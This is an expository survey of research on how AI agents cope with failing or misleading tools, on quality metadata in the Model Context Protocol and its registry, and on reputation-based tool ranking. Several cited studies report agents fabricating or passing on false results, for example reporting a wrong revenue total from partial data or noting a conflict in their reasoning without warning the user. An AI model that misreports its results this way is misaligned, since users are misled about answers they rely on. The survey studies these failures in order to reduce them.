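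Recovery from faults may improve only slowly as models get larger. Among the six open models in the study, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in completing tasks without faults, but only about 5 points in recovering from faults. Six models is a small sample for fitting a trend, though.

### Recovery from visible errors

Agents can mishandle even visible errors. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the same call will often work the second time. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of such cases, and one of those five never did. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

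Part of the problem is how the error reaches the model. Woo and colleagues added a message after the failed call that restated the error and indicated whether a retry was likely to help. On Zhu and colleagues' tasks with visible errors, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. An agent can safely retry a request for a forecast, but retrying an order might place it twice.

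An agent that can't recover from a tool failure can still report it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and introduced faults in 2,100 runs. When the system denied access to a file, the agents gave a correct answer in 6.6% of runs, reported failure or gave no result in 78.1%, and asserted something wrong or unsupported in the other 15.3%.

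The agents were less honest when a tool returned only part of the data and no error, and gave a false answer in 38.3% of those runs. In one case, an agent added up the half of the rows it received and reported total revenue of $32,000. The correct total was $48,750.

In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues also told the agents never to invent a value. This instruction cut false answers from 15% to 6% when a tool denied access, but left them at about 40% when it returned partial data, probably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

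### How often agents pass on a false result

The most detailed study of plausible wrong answers is by Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned:

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false but believable answer, such as naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor.
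- **A sub-agent**, which is a second language model that does part of the work. It summarised documents, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary. One altered summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
- **A code executor.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and, in half of the problems, also reversed its sign.

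When the tool returns false content, the adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer uses it. The override rate is the same share, calculated only for items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

Suppose a search tool returns false answers to 100 questions and the agent repeats 68 of them. The agent's adoption rate is 68%. If the agent could have answered 50 of the questions from memory but repeats the false answer to 28 of those, its override rate is 28 out of 50, or 56%.

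The override rate matters because adoption alone isn't necessarily a mistake. People give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know, and an agent that knows nothing about a subject has little reason to reject a believable answer. These are the averages across the 14 models:

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
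| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The models replaced a correct answer with a false one from the search results more than half the time. Some of this is defensible, because memory goes out of date and all the relevant search results supported the false answer. But the models still switched 53.9% of the time on facts that never change. All 14 models had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

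The code executor results are stronger evidence of misplaced trust, because the models could do most of the arithmetic themselves. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the problems without the tool, but accepted a false output on 49.1% of those it could solve. On average, the models accepted 35.5% of false outputs, and they caught conspicuous errors more often than subtle ones. They accepted 56.3% of the false outputs that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it.

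The models still accepted some obvious errors. When the search results gave an answer to a completely different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models adopted it 12.6% of the time.

Models also differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 8.3% of the false outputs from the code executor, and GPT-5.4-nano accepted 60.4%. In a smaller test of four stronger models on 90 search questions, the adoption rate was 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. Their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered each question only once with the altered results, so the differences between the four mean little.

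Models seem to trust a false answer more when it comes from a tool, at least in arithmetic. Six models accepted a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from a code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when it was in the user's message. The prompt in the code-executor case also told the models to use the tool to solve the problem, which may explain part of the difference.

Small errors can do more damage in longer tasks. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact with one tool and then use it in a calculation with another. The models got over 98% of these tasks right when both tools returned correct results, and 20% to 26% right when both returned false ones.

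### Doubting a result and using it anyway

Agents often seem to notice something wrong when a tool returns a false result. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its outputs were false than when they were correct. An agent might still accept a false result because nothing about it seemed odd.

The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which two Qwen models accepted a false output from the code executor and gave it to the user. Before answering, the models had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, respectively, and had written down the correct value in 73% and 64%.

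Agents rarely told users about these doubts. Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content came with a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

These figures cover only the runs in which the agent accepted the false result. They leave out runs in which an agent doubted the result and rejected it, so they don't show that doubt is useless. Other comparisons suggest that reasoning helps. The ordinary version of the larger Qwen model accepted 37.9% of the false code outputs, while the version that reasons before answering accepted 19.2%. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when they stopped their agents from reasoning in writing.

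### Telling agents to check

If agents notice problems but don't act on them, an instruction might help. Yang and colleagues tried three with six of the models:

- **Compare** the result with what you already know and with the requirements of the task.
- **Verify** a result that conflicts with what you know by making one different check, not by repeating the same call.
- **Disclose** any conflict to the user and explain the basis for the answer.

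In the table, accuracy is for correct tool results and adoption is for false ones. A good instruction lowers adoption without lowering accuracy.

| | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption, web search | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Adoption, sub-agent | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Adoption, code executor | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
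| Accuracy, web search | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy, sub-agent | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy, code executor | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Comparing lowered adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made the models reject some correct results. For search, nearly all of the resulting drop in accuracy came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models' accuracy changed by less than one point. Verifying barely reduced accuracy, so it looks like the better default.

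The experiment may understate how much verification can help. A second search returned the same false answer, and the code executor distorted every output for a given problem by the same factor, so an agent that checked with the same tool often could not get a better answer. The figures may also understate disclosure, since false content repeated in an answer counts as adopted even if the answer warns the user.

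None of the instructions came close to solving the problem. Further training did little better. Yang and colleagues trained three models, and only one method lowered adoption in all three, by at most 4.7 points. They also tried adding reliability labels, a form of quality metadata, to search results.

Training an agent to resist wrong tool results can also make it reject correct ones, and a test that measures only resistance would miss this. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) measured both in small open models. Before any extra training, four of the models kept their own correct answer against a wrong tool result in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. Training on examples raised this share from 10.9% to 53.4% for one of the four, Mistral 7B. But the share of cases in which it accepted a correct tool result after getting the answer wrong itself fell from 86.0% to 57.9%.

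### Testing choice and trust together

Yang and colleagues measured how much agents trusted search results, but the agents couldn't switch to another search service. The study therefore can't show whether an agent with three weather services would query a second one after a doubtful forecast.

Zhu and colleagues did provide substitute tools, but whichever tool the agent picked first was the one that failed, so no first choice was better than another. The tools' wrong answers were also easier to recognise than a forecast that is off by a few degrees.

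An experiment to study both how agents choose between tools and whether they notice bad answers would need several tools that do the same job and whose accuracy the researchers control. One weather service might be wrong in 30% of calls and another in 5%. The researchers would swap names, descriptions and list positions between the services to separate the effects of these features from the effect of accuracy. They would then record which service the agent called first, whether it consulted another, and which forecast it gave the user. Some runs should contain only correct forecasts, to identify agents that waste time and money by always checking a second service.

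The services would also need independent sources of error. Suppose two services are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 64% of cases, exactly one is right in 32%, and both are wrong in 4%. An agent that asks both would see a disagreement in at least 89% of the cases where one or both are wrong. If both services resell the same data, they will return the same wrong forecast, and a second call won't reveal the error.

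When two services disagree, the agent needs a third source or a record of each service's past accuracy to tell which one is right.

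## Standardised metadata about tool quality

One way to give agents a record of a tool's quality is to publish it beside the tool's description. If every weather service listed its speed, failure rate and accuracy in the same format, an agent could compare them before calling any of them. This helps only if the figures are true, mean the same thing for every service, and are available to whatever component chooses the service.

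### A sample record

A record for one forecast tool might look like this (the tool and the numbers are invented):

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Median response time | 0.4 s |
| Slowest-5% response time | 2.8 s |
| Success rate | 98.0% of 5,000 calls |
| Accuracy | 91% of 500 forecasts within 2°C, on City Forecast Test 2 |
| Price | $0.002 per call |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Date of measurement | 2–8 November 2026 |
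| Measured by | An independent testing company |

Half of the calls finish within the median time, and 95% finish within the slowest-5% time, which is 2.8 seconds here. The second figure matters because agents often make many calls. If slow calls occur at random, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will take longer than 2.8 seconds.

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Suppose that of the 5,000 calls, 40 returned an error, 60 hadn't finished after ten seconds, and 150 returned an empty forecast without an error. The success rate is 99.2% if only errors count as failures, 98.0% if unfinished calls count too, and 95.0% if empty forecasts also count. A provider free to choose the definition would presumably count only errors. Leaving the 60 unfinished calls out of the response times would also make the service look faster than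 it was.

Metadata that reports a tool's accuracy needs to include the test used, and sometimes the model used in the test. A tester can check a forecast against the next day's temperature, but the value of a search result depends on which model reads it. When Chu and colleagues scored search providers, the model Qwen3-30B read the results and wrote the answers. A stronger model might get good answers from results that Qwen3-30B couldn't use, so the same provider could have two different accuracy figures.

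The number of test cases matters too. With 500 forecasts, the margin of error on 91% is about 2.5 percentage points, so a rival tool that scores 90% on a similar test may be just as good.

Alongside the price, the record should show whether the provider charges for failed calls. Readers can use the version and date to check whether the figures still apply, although a provider can change the data behind a remote service without changing the version number. The record should also include the tester's location and the number of simultaneous calls, since Tavily and Brave swapped places in Chu and colleagues' speed test when the timing of the calls changed.

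### What the current formats contain

The Model Context Protocol project released the current version of its specification on 28 July 2026. A tool's entry still has no field for any of the performance figures in the sample record. The nearest thing is the optional annotations, which consist of a display title and four yes-or-no hints:

| Annotation | What the provider declares |
| --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything |
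| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web |

These are the provider's own claims. The Model Context Protocol schema, which defines the fields, warns clients never to base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers. The same caution would surely apply to a provider's claim that its tool succeeds 98% of the time.

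In a March 2026 post about annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinctions. If a user installs three weather servers, such a client would treat all three as trusted, including any with exaggerated metadata.

The same post lists five open proposals for new annotations or related features, all concerning risk or governance, such as marking secrets or unsafe output. The maintainers suggest asking what a client would do differently because of a new field, and whether the field is useful without trust. With a response-time field, a host could prefer the faster tool, but the field would be of little use if the host couldn't trust the reported time.

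A provider can publish a success rate without waiting for a new annotation by putting it in the tool entry's `_meta` field, which holds custom data. The maintainers recommend trying out ideas there first. But ordinary clients ignore custom fields they don't recognise, so the success rate would affect only hosts whose developers had written code to read it.

The protocol already has a way to handle one kind of staleness. When a server sends its list of tools, it also states how long the client may reuse the list, for example five minutes. A quality record could have an expiry time too, though a sensible one would depend on the field. A price might stay accurate for a month and a response time for an hour.

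### What the registry leaves to others

An entry in the official registry gives a server's name, description and version, along with where to find it and how to run it. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. This makes it harder to impersonate a well-known weather company, for example, but it doesn't show that the company's forecasts are accurate.

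The Model Context Protocol documentation calls the registry's metadata "deliberately unopinionated" and leaves ratings to marketplaces that copy its data. An early version of the *MCP Registry FAQ* put quality assessment "explicitly out of scope". Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove servers that don't work, but not servers that are low-quality, buggy or the same as others. They also tell readers to assume little or no moderation, which is consistent with the many servers that failed to start in Afsar's random sample.

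Publishers can add up to 4 KB of their own metadata to a registry entry, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The sample record would easily fit, but the registry is a poor place for it. Metadata is fixed once a version is published, so a provider would have to release a new version to update an old response time. An entry also describes a whole server, which may offer both a fast tool and a slow one.

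Marketplaces have more freedom because they can add data to their own copies. *MCP Registry Aggregators*, a guide for such marketplaces, gives an example with a user rating of 4.5, a download count of 12,345, and a security scan that found no vulnerabilities. Only the scan has a date, and the rating doesn't include the number of raters. The format can hold quality data, but an agent couldn't tell from these three items which of two email services delivers more messages.

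A marketplace can also make fields compulsory. Anthropic requires servers in its directory to provide the applicable annotations for their tools, particularly the title and the read-only and destructive hints. Most tools in Afsar's sample from the official registry had no annotations. A marketplace could also require a dated quality record, though it would still need to check the figures.

### An earlier attempt with web services

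The idea is more than 20 years old. In 2000, IBM, Microsoft and Ariba launched a public directory of web services, which are programs that other programs can call over the internet. Its entries followed a standard called UDDI. They described what each service did and how to call it, but had no dedicated fields for performance.

In 2003, the researcher Shuping Ran proposed adding such fields, along with a certifier to check each provider's figures. Other researchers suggested similar schemes, but the public directory didn't adopt them. IBM, Microsoft and SAP, which were then running the directory, closed it in January 2006.

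This history provides little evidence about whether quality fields would have worked, because the directory closed without trying them. A common explanation for its failure is that developers already knew which companies they wanted to work with, so few programs needed to search for a service on their own. Agents that search large catalogues do have that need, but providers would still have a reason to overstate the quality of their services, which is the problem Ran's certifier was meant to solve.

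### Who stands behind a figure

A quality figure can come from the provider, from an outside tester, or from records of real use. The sample record would look the same in each case, but how much to trust its 98% figure depends on the source.

The provider has the most data, since it sees every call that reaches its service. But it can also report only its best week, or leave out failures that it blames on the user's connection. If nobody checks the figure, "98% success" is no more reliable than a claim that the tool is "world-class", because the provider can invent either one. A digital signature can prove who published the figure and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was true to begin with.

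An outside tester can send the same requests to every provider and apply the same definitions, which makes the results comparable. The main difficulty is keeping up with new releases. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes an index of 74,101 MCP servers that together averaged 3,657 releases a day over 30 days. Testing each release with 500 requests would take about 1.8 million calls a day, and many of those calls would cost money or need an account. A tester could reasonably cover the 50 most used weather services, but not every server. Providers might also recognise the tester's requests and give them priority, so a careful tester would disguise them.

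Records of use come from hosts or routers that log what happens to real calls. They cover real requests at real levels of demand and stay up to date without extra test calls. However, logs easily capture errors and response times but usually don't show whether a forecast was right. They also provide little evidence about tools that agents rarely call. For example, a tool that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding on all of its first 20 calls.

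How often agents use a tool does not measure how well it works. Nordic APIs' *7 MCP Registries Worth Checking Out* describes a marketplace, MCP.SO, that ranks servers by call volume, and warns that this can favour busy servers over reliable ones. Such a ranking may also reinforce itself. If agents call a weather service because it is listed first, those calls add to its call volume and may keep it first.

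Schipper's index labels each piece of security information by what supports it. "Attested" means a verifiable record exists, such as a published vulnerability report. "Reported" means a registry or directory made the claim, and "inferred" means the information is an automated guess based on a pattern. Few servers have much attested information. Only 5,143 of the 74,101 servers are published on the software distribution services npm or PyPI, and 2,122 of those have a build attestation, a cryptographic record of how the package was made. A quality record could use similar labels, so that an agent doesn't give a provider's own figure of 98% the same weight as a tester's.

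### Grades that measure something else

Even an honest, independent grade can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Teng Li (2026), in *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers*, graded servers with a lint tool, a program that checks text or code for common faults without testing the service. The tool checks for faults such as missing explanations of arguments, confusing names and overlong entries. Fifteen servers got an A and eleven got a D or an F. An old, unmaintained Slack server scored 97 out of 100 because someone had documented every tool carefully.

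Four of the graded servers also appear in Luo and colleagues' comparison of search servers. Li gave Exa, Tavily and Brave an A, while Firecrawl came last of the 36 with a score of 57. In Luo and colleagues' test, Firecrawl led to the most correct answers of the four and Exa to the fewest. An agent that chose by Li's documentation grades would therefore have avoided the server that led to the most correct answers. However, four servers are too few to establish a pattern, and the servers had probably changed in the 15 months between the two studies.

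The lint score is useful for its intended purpose. Li gave a model simple tasks and found that it picked the right tool every time on well-documented servers but only 84% of the time on Firecrawl, where it confused tools such as `extract` and `scrape`. When the server could not do a task, the model correctly declined every time on small, well-documented servers but only half the time on Firecrawl. These results are good reasons to fix the documentation. But adding missing explanations of its arguments raised another server, Context7, from a C to a perfect score without making the service faster or more accurate.

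The scanners that produce security scores are often wrong. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also often disagreed.

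Even a correct warning can't help an agent choose between three weather services if it applies to nearly every server. The results also depend heavily on the scanner. Schipper's own scanner, by contrast, puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Some of the difference may come from scanning different servers and using different thresholds, but a marketplace could make the same server look safe or dangerous by switching scanners.

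Better scanners are possible. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes one, SCAN-MCP, which its developers ran on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. They confirmed 124 of 150 findings by hand, or about 83%. That may understate the scanner's precision, because they counted a finding as unconfirmed when they lacked something needed to test it. The figure doesn't show how many real problems the scanner missed. A secure tool can also do its job badly, as when a weather service gives bad forecasts.

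Schipper also points out that many dashboards show the same green mark for a server that passed a check and for one that nobody checked. Schipper's index shows "insufficient evidence" when a server would otherwise get a good grade but the scanner hasn't read its code, as was the case for 1,944 servers. A quality record needs the same distinction, so it should include the number of calls, as in "no failures in 5,000 calls", because "no failures" alone could mean that nobody has tried the tool.

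### Whether agents would use the fields

Yang and colleagues tested whether labels make agents more careful with false search results. They attached a label to the results, such as a source name or a reliability rating, and told six models to consider it when selecting information. These are the average shares of cases in which the models gave the false answer:

| Label on the false results | Adoption rate |
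| --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |

The models repeated false answers least often when the answers were labelled "Low", but they still repeated about seven in ten of them. Words had a somewhat larger effect than numbers. The models' rate of repeating false answers was 4.6 points lower with "Low" than with "High", while the difference between 0.10 and 0.95 was 2.2 points.

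Some of the drop from 75.4% was probably not caused by the labels' content. The unlabelled runs didn't include the instruction to consider labels, and GPT-OSS-20B's adoption fell from 81.4% to 74.6% even when the label was "High". Comparing "Low" with "High" avoids this problem. All six models adopted fewer false answers when the label was "Low", by between 0.9 points (GPT-5.4-mini) and 7.4 points (GPT-OSS-20B).

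This is weak evidence about how agents choose tools, because the labels arrived after the agent had called the search tool. The agent had no other search service to switch to, so rejecting the result could leave it with only its memory. An agent loses nothing by choosing the better-rated of two weather services, so ratings might have a larger effect there. But Yang and colleagues explicitly told the models to consider the labels, which an ordinary host might not do. The table also covers only false results, so it doesn't show whether a "Low" label makes agents reject correct ones.

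Wang's experiments with tool descriptions come closer to testing quality metadata, because the models were choosing between tools. The models responded about as strongly to empty praise as to checkable facts. But those facts described what a tool could handle and did not include measurements of how well it worked.

A direct test would offer a model two tools with identical descriptions but different quality records, such as success rates of 98% and 80%. Researchers would swap the records between the tools and list the tools in both orders. They would also vary who had supposedly measured each success rate, and leave some records blank. If the model trusted a 98% success rate reported by the provider as readily as one measured by an independent tester, publishing these records would reward providers for making numbers up.

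The host program could read the quality record instead of the model. The standard tool entry leaves out quality figures, so the host's developer would already have to add them to the prompt for the model to use them. The developer could instead write a rule that drops any weather service with a success rate below 95% and picks the most accurate of the rest. The program would apply the rule the same way every time, however the services were described. But unless the developer allowed for the margin of error, the program would send every request to a service that scored 91% for accuracy and none to one that scored 90%.

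## Ranking tools by their past results

A host or router can record how each tool has performed and rank the tools by those results, so it doesn't have to trust figures that providers publish. The ranking still has to take the request into account, because a reliable tool may be the wrong kind for the task, such as a calculator when the user wants a forecast.

### Adding a record to the text match

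Suppose two weather services compete for the question about Paris. Service A has the better-worded description, but service B succeeds more often. A router could combine the two facts in a weighted average:

score = 0.7 × text match + 0.3 × success rate.

| Tool | Text match | Success rate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather service A | 0.71 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Weather service B | 0.66 | 95% | 0.75 |
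| Calculator | 0.12 | 99% | 0.38 |

(The numbers are invented.) A ranks first on text alone, but B ranks first once the record counts, and would rank above A with any weight on the record above one sixth. The calculator has the best record but ranks last, and would overtake B only if the record's weight were above 93%.

A language model can also use the success record directly if the host puts it in the prompt. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 current models 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. When the better tool had just failed by chance, and the models' memory held only an irrelevant note, they picked the worse tool 0.4% of the time. So models do use a success record, at least when the prompt describes it as authoritative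 and the gap between the tools is large. The experiment doesn't show whether they would be more sceptical of a provider's own figures.

Many agents also write lessons for themselves after a task. When the models' memory held a lesson they had written about the chance failure, they picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, although the lesson added no evidence to the log. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, while Qwen 3.8 Max did it in 39.1% of cases. Some of these choices are defensible, because most of the effect came from logs that didn't rule out a continuing fault. But counts of successes and failures seem safer to store than advice based on the latest result.

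### OATS: learning which requests a tool suits

OATS, short for Outcome-Aware Tool Selection, is the method that Chen and colleagues tested on the meeting-transcript tool that had scored below a stock-trading tool. It leaves the descriptions alone and changes the vectors that the retriever compares:

1. For each past request, it finds the tools that match best and notes which of them were right.
2. For each tool, it averages the vectors of the requests for which the tool was right. It separately averages those for which the tool matched well but was wrong.
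3. It moves the tool's vector towards the first average and away from the second: new vector = 0.7 × old vector + 0.3 × average of right requests − 0.1 × average of wrong requests.
4. It goes through these steps three times in all, because the new vectors lead to new mistakes.
5. It keeps the result only if the new vectors find the right tools more often on a separate set of requests.

The transcript tool's description is mostly a marketing slogan. In the past data, the tool was the right choice for four requests, all about what people had said in meetings or calls, and the wrong choice for seven others, such as one for a recurring call reminder. After the adjustment, its score for the request about the strategy call rose from 0.276 to 0.440, while the stock-trading tool's score rose only from 0.337 to 0.343. The transcript tool, which was the right one for this request, now ranked first.

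On MetaTool's similar-choices test, OATS put the right tool first for 83.4% of requests, compared with 66.4% for the unadjusted vectors. ChatGPT scored 69.1% on the same test in 2023, so OATS's lead over it is weak evidence of how OATS compares with current models. On a larger collection of 2,413 tools, OATS slightly improved the order of the top five but did not improve the first choice. That collection had only 357 training requests, so OATS had no past results to learn from for most tools.

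Chen and colleagues counted a tool as successful if the answer key listed it as relevant, without running it. The 83.4% is therefore not evidence about operational quality. OATS learned what each tool is for, which a clearer description might also have explained.

Data from real calls would only partly change this. The formula uses averages, so the number of successes and failures doesn't affect the result. Suppose two weather services receive the same mix of requests, and one fails at random on 30% of them and the other on 5%. Their averages will be about the same, so OATS will treat them almost identically. The data would help more if a service failed on a particular kind of request, such as forecasts for mountain villages, because its vector would then move away from those requests.

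### RATED: learning from failed calls

Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, put the record directly into the ranking. Their system picks the ten tools that best match the request and ranks them by

score = 0.75 × text match + 0.15 × bandit score + 0.10 × metadata score.

The text match is the cosine similarity between the request and the tool's text, calculated with a model that Chen and Liao trained on about 70,000 artificial requests.

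The bandit score comes from a bandit algorithm, a method that learns which option is best by trying options and seeing only the result of the one it tried. It estimates how likely each tool is to succeed on requests like the current one, then adds a bonus for uncertainty so that tools with little history get a chance:

bandit score = estimated success + 0.1 × uncertainty.

After each call, the algorithm records a 1 for success or a 0 for an error or timeout, and reduces the weight of that tool's earlier results by 5%. A result therefore counts about half as much after 14 more calls to the same tool.

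The metadata score is fixed. Half of it is the similarity between the tool's name and its description, 30% depends on which platform lists the tool, and 20% depends on the length of its description and tags. Chen and Liao call this a reliability score, but none of it measures whether the tool works, and a provider could raise it by writing a longer description.

They tested the system on EcoAgent, their collection of 5,172 tools from four platforms for building agents. In a simulation, 30% of the tools needed for the test requests broke permanently after 2,000 choices. The table covers the next 3,000 choices, and its last column shows how often a method chose the tool in the answer key and that tool still worked.

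| Method | Chose a broken tool | Chose the right tool, and it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retriever from ToolLLM, an earlier project | 86.2% | 10.5% |
| Standard text matcher | 21.2% | 75.7% |
| Standard matcher, trying up to three tools | 19.1% | 82.9% |
| Standard matcher, banning a tool after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |
| RATED without call results | 19.4% | 78.7% |
| Full RATED | 2.9% | 82.1% |

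Chen and Liao emphasise that RATED cuts the rate of choosing broken tools from 86.2% to 2.9%. But better text matching and the metadata score lower it to 19.4% before RATED uses any call results. The call results account for the remaining 16.5 points, which is still a large benefit because it is an almost sevenfold reduction.

A simple ban worked about as well, raising the last column by 4.5 points over the standard matcher, compared with the 3.4 points RATED gained there from call results. The test favours bans, though, because the broken tools never recovered. In real use, a ban could permanently exclude a good weather service after one timeout.

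Neither column shows whether the agent found a good substitute. If the weather service in the answer key is broken, the last column counts switching to an equivalent service as a failure. The middle column would count even a switch to a calculator as an improvement. SPLADE-v3, a text-matching method, chose broken tools only 9.1% of the time but found the right working tool only 15.8% of the time.

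### Pooling records from many agents

A single agent may call a weather service too rarely to learn how reliable it is. If the service succeeds 90% of the time, 20 calls give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If 100 agents each make 20 calls and share the results, the margin falls to about 1.3 points.

Faghih and colleagues suggest collecting such histories from many agents and combining them through a trusted third party or a decentralised protocol. A third party can investigate suspicious reports, but everyone has to trust it. With a decentralised protocol, the participants maintain a shared record that none of them controls, but even if they agree on what agents reported, the reports may be false. Faghih and colleagues didn't build or test either version.

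Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a system of the first kind, called Cairn. An agent looks up a tool's score, uses the tool, and then submits a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) with its reasons. Cairn gives each tool two running totals, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1. A rating of *s* from an agent that used the tool adds *s* to *a* and 1 − *s* to *b*. The amount of evidence, *n*, is *a* + *b* − 2. Then:

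average = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

confidence = *n* ÷ (*n* + 3)

score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

With little evidence, the score stays close to 0.5. Old ratings also fade, losing half their weight every three days. The formula gives these results for some invented histories:

| Ratings received | Average | Confidence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
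| One of 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Two of 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Eighteen of 1, two of 0 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same twenty, three days later | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| The same twenty, nine days later | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

A single bad rating barely lowers a new tool's score, and a good tool can't keep a high score on past results alone. In a simulation where agents called and rated one another, the final scores of agents that were sometimes wrong differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average.

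Users can apply different standards to the same score. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public record and trust as the threshold each party sets for itself. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella might accept a weather service that an airline would reject.

### New tools and popular tools

A new weather service has no past results to rank it by. OATS falls back on the service's description and RATED on its metadata, so at first its ranking again depends on wording. Chen and Liao haven't yet tested RATED on newly added tools.

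*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) ranks tools by which ones successful agents called next after the same sequence of calls. When the sequence is new, it matches descriptions instead, which can lower accuracy. In one test, the model Grok-4-20 chose correctly 70.8% of the time from ten tools that TRACER had picked, 62.4% when it saw every tool, and 35.8% from ten picked by description alone. So when there is no history to use, showing the model every tool may work better than filtering the list by description.

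A router could also test a new tool before relying on it. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) applies this idea to choosing between a plain language model and a full agent. The method runs both on a small set of questions and consults the results when similar questions arrive. Fifty trial requests would be enough to identify a weather service that barely works, but for a service with a 90% success rate, the margin of error would still be about 8 percentage points.

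Popular tools, by contrast, benefit from having many ratings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "reputation capture" for the loop in which well-rated agents attract more work, and so more ratings, regardless of their quality. Cairn's formula can contribute to this loop. A flawless weather service that gets one rating a day would settle at a score of about 0.70, because its ratings fade almost as fast as they arrive. A service that is right 90% of the time and gets 100 ratings a day would settle at about 0.90.

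The usual response is to keep sending some requests to lower-ranked tools, as RATED's uncertainty bonus is meant to do. Chard and colleagues tested this in simulation by measuring how well Cairn identified agents that always answered wrongly. They used F1, which here combines the share of flagged agents that were bad with the share of bad agents that were flagged. Cairn's F1 was 1.00 when agents chose one another at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the agents' scores. It fell to 0.07 when they called only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because low-scoring agents stopped receiving the calls that would have shown whether they were bad.

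The strict rule may still protect users from bad agents, since nobody calls them. But it also shuts out a good tool that had an unlucky start, and an unrated tool can never qualify because its confidence is zero. Sending such tools some requests avoids this, but users get some worse answers.

### Judging the result and finding the fault

RATED counts only errors and timeouts as failures, so a forecast that is ten degrees off would improve a service's record. Cairn can have a small language model read each call and part of its result, then submit a rating. Chard and colleagues compared two such judges on 3,306 comments from a social network for agents. Their ratings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.85, and differed most on comments of middling quality. This agreement doesn't prove that either judge was right. Both could miss the bad forecast, because they can't determine the true temperature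 from the text.

A router can check a forecast the next day, but for many other requests it would need occasional test questions with known answers.

Even a clear failure may not be the tool's fault. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) diagnosed about 6,900 failures by 20 models working with real MCP servers and attributed 63.3% of them to the models' reasoning. The other 36.7% involved tool use, but even these include cases in which the model never called a tool. A router that lowered a tool's score after every failed task would therefore often lower it because of the agent's mistakes.

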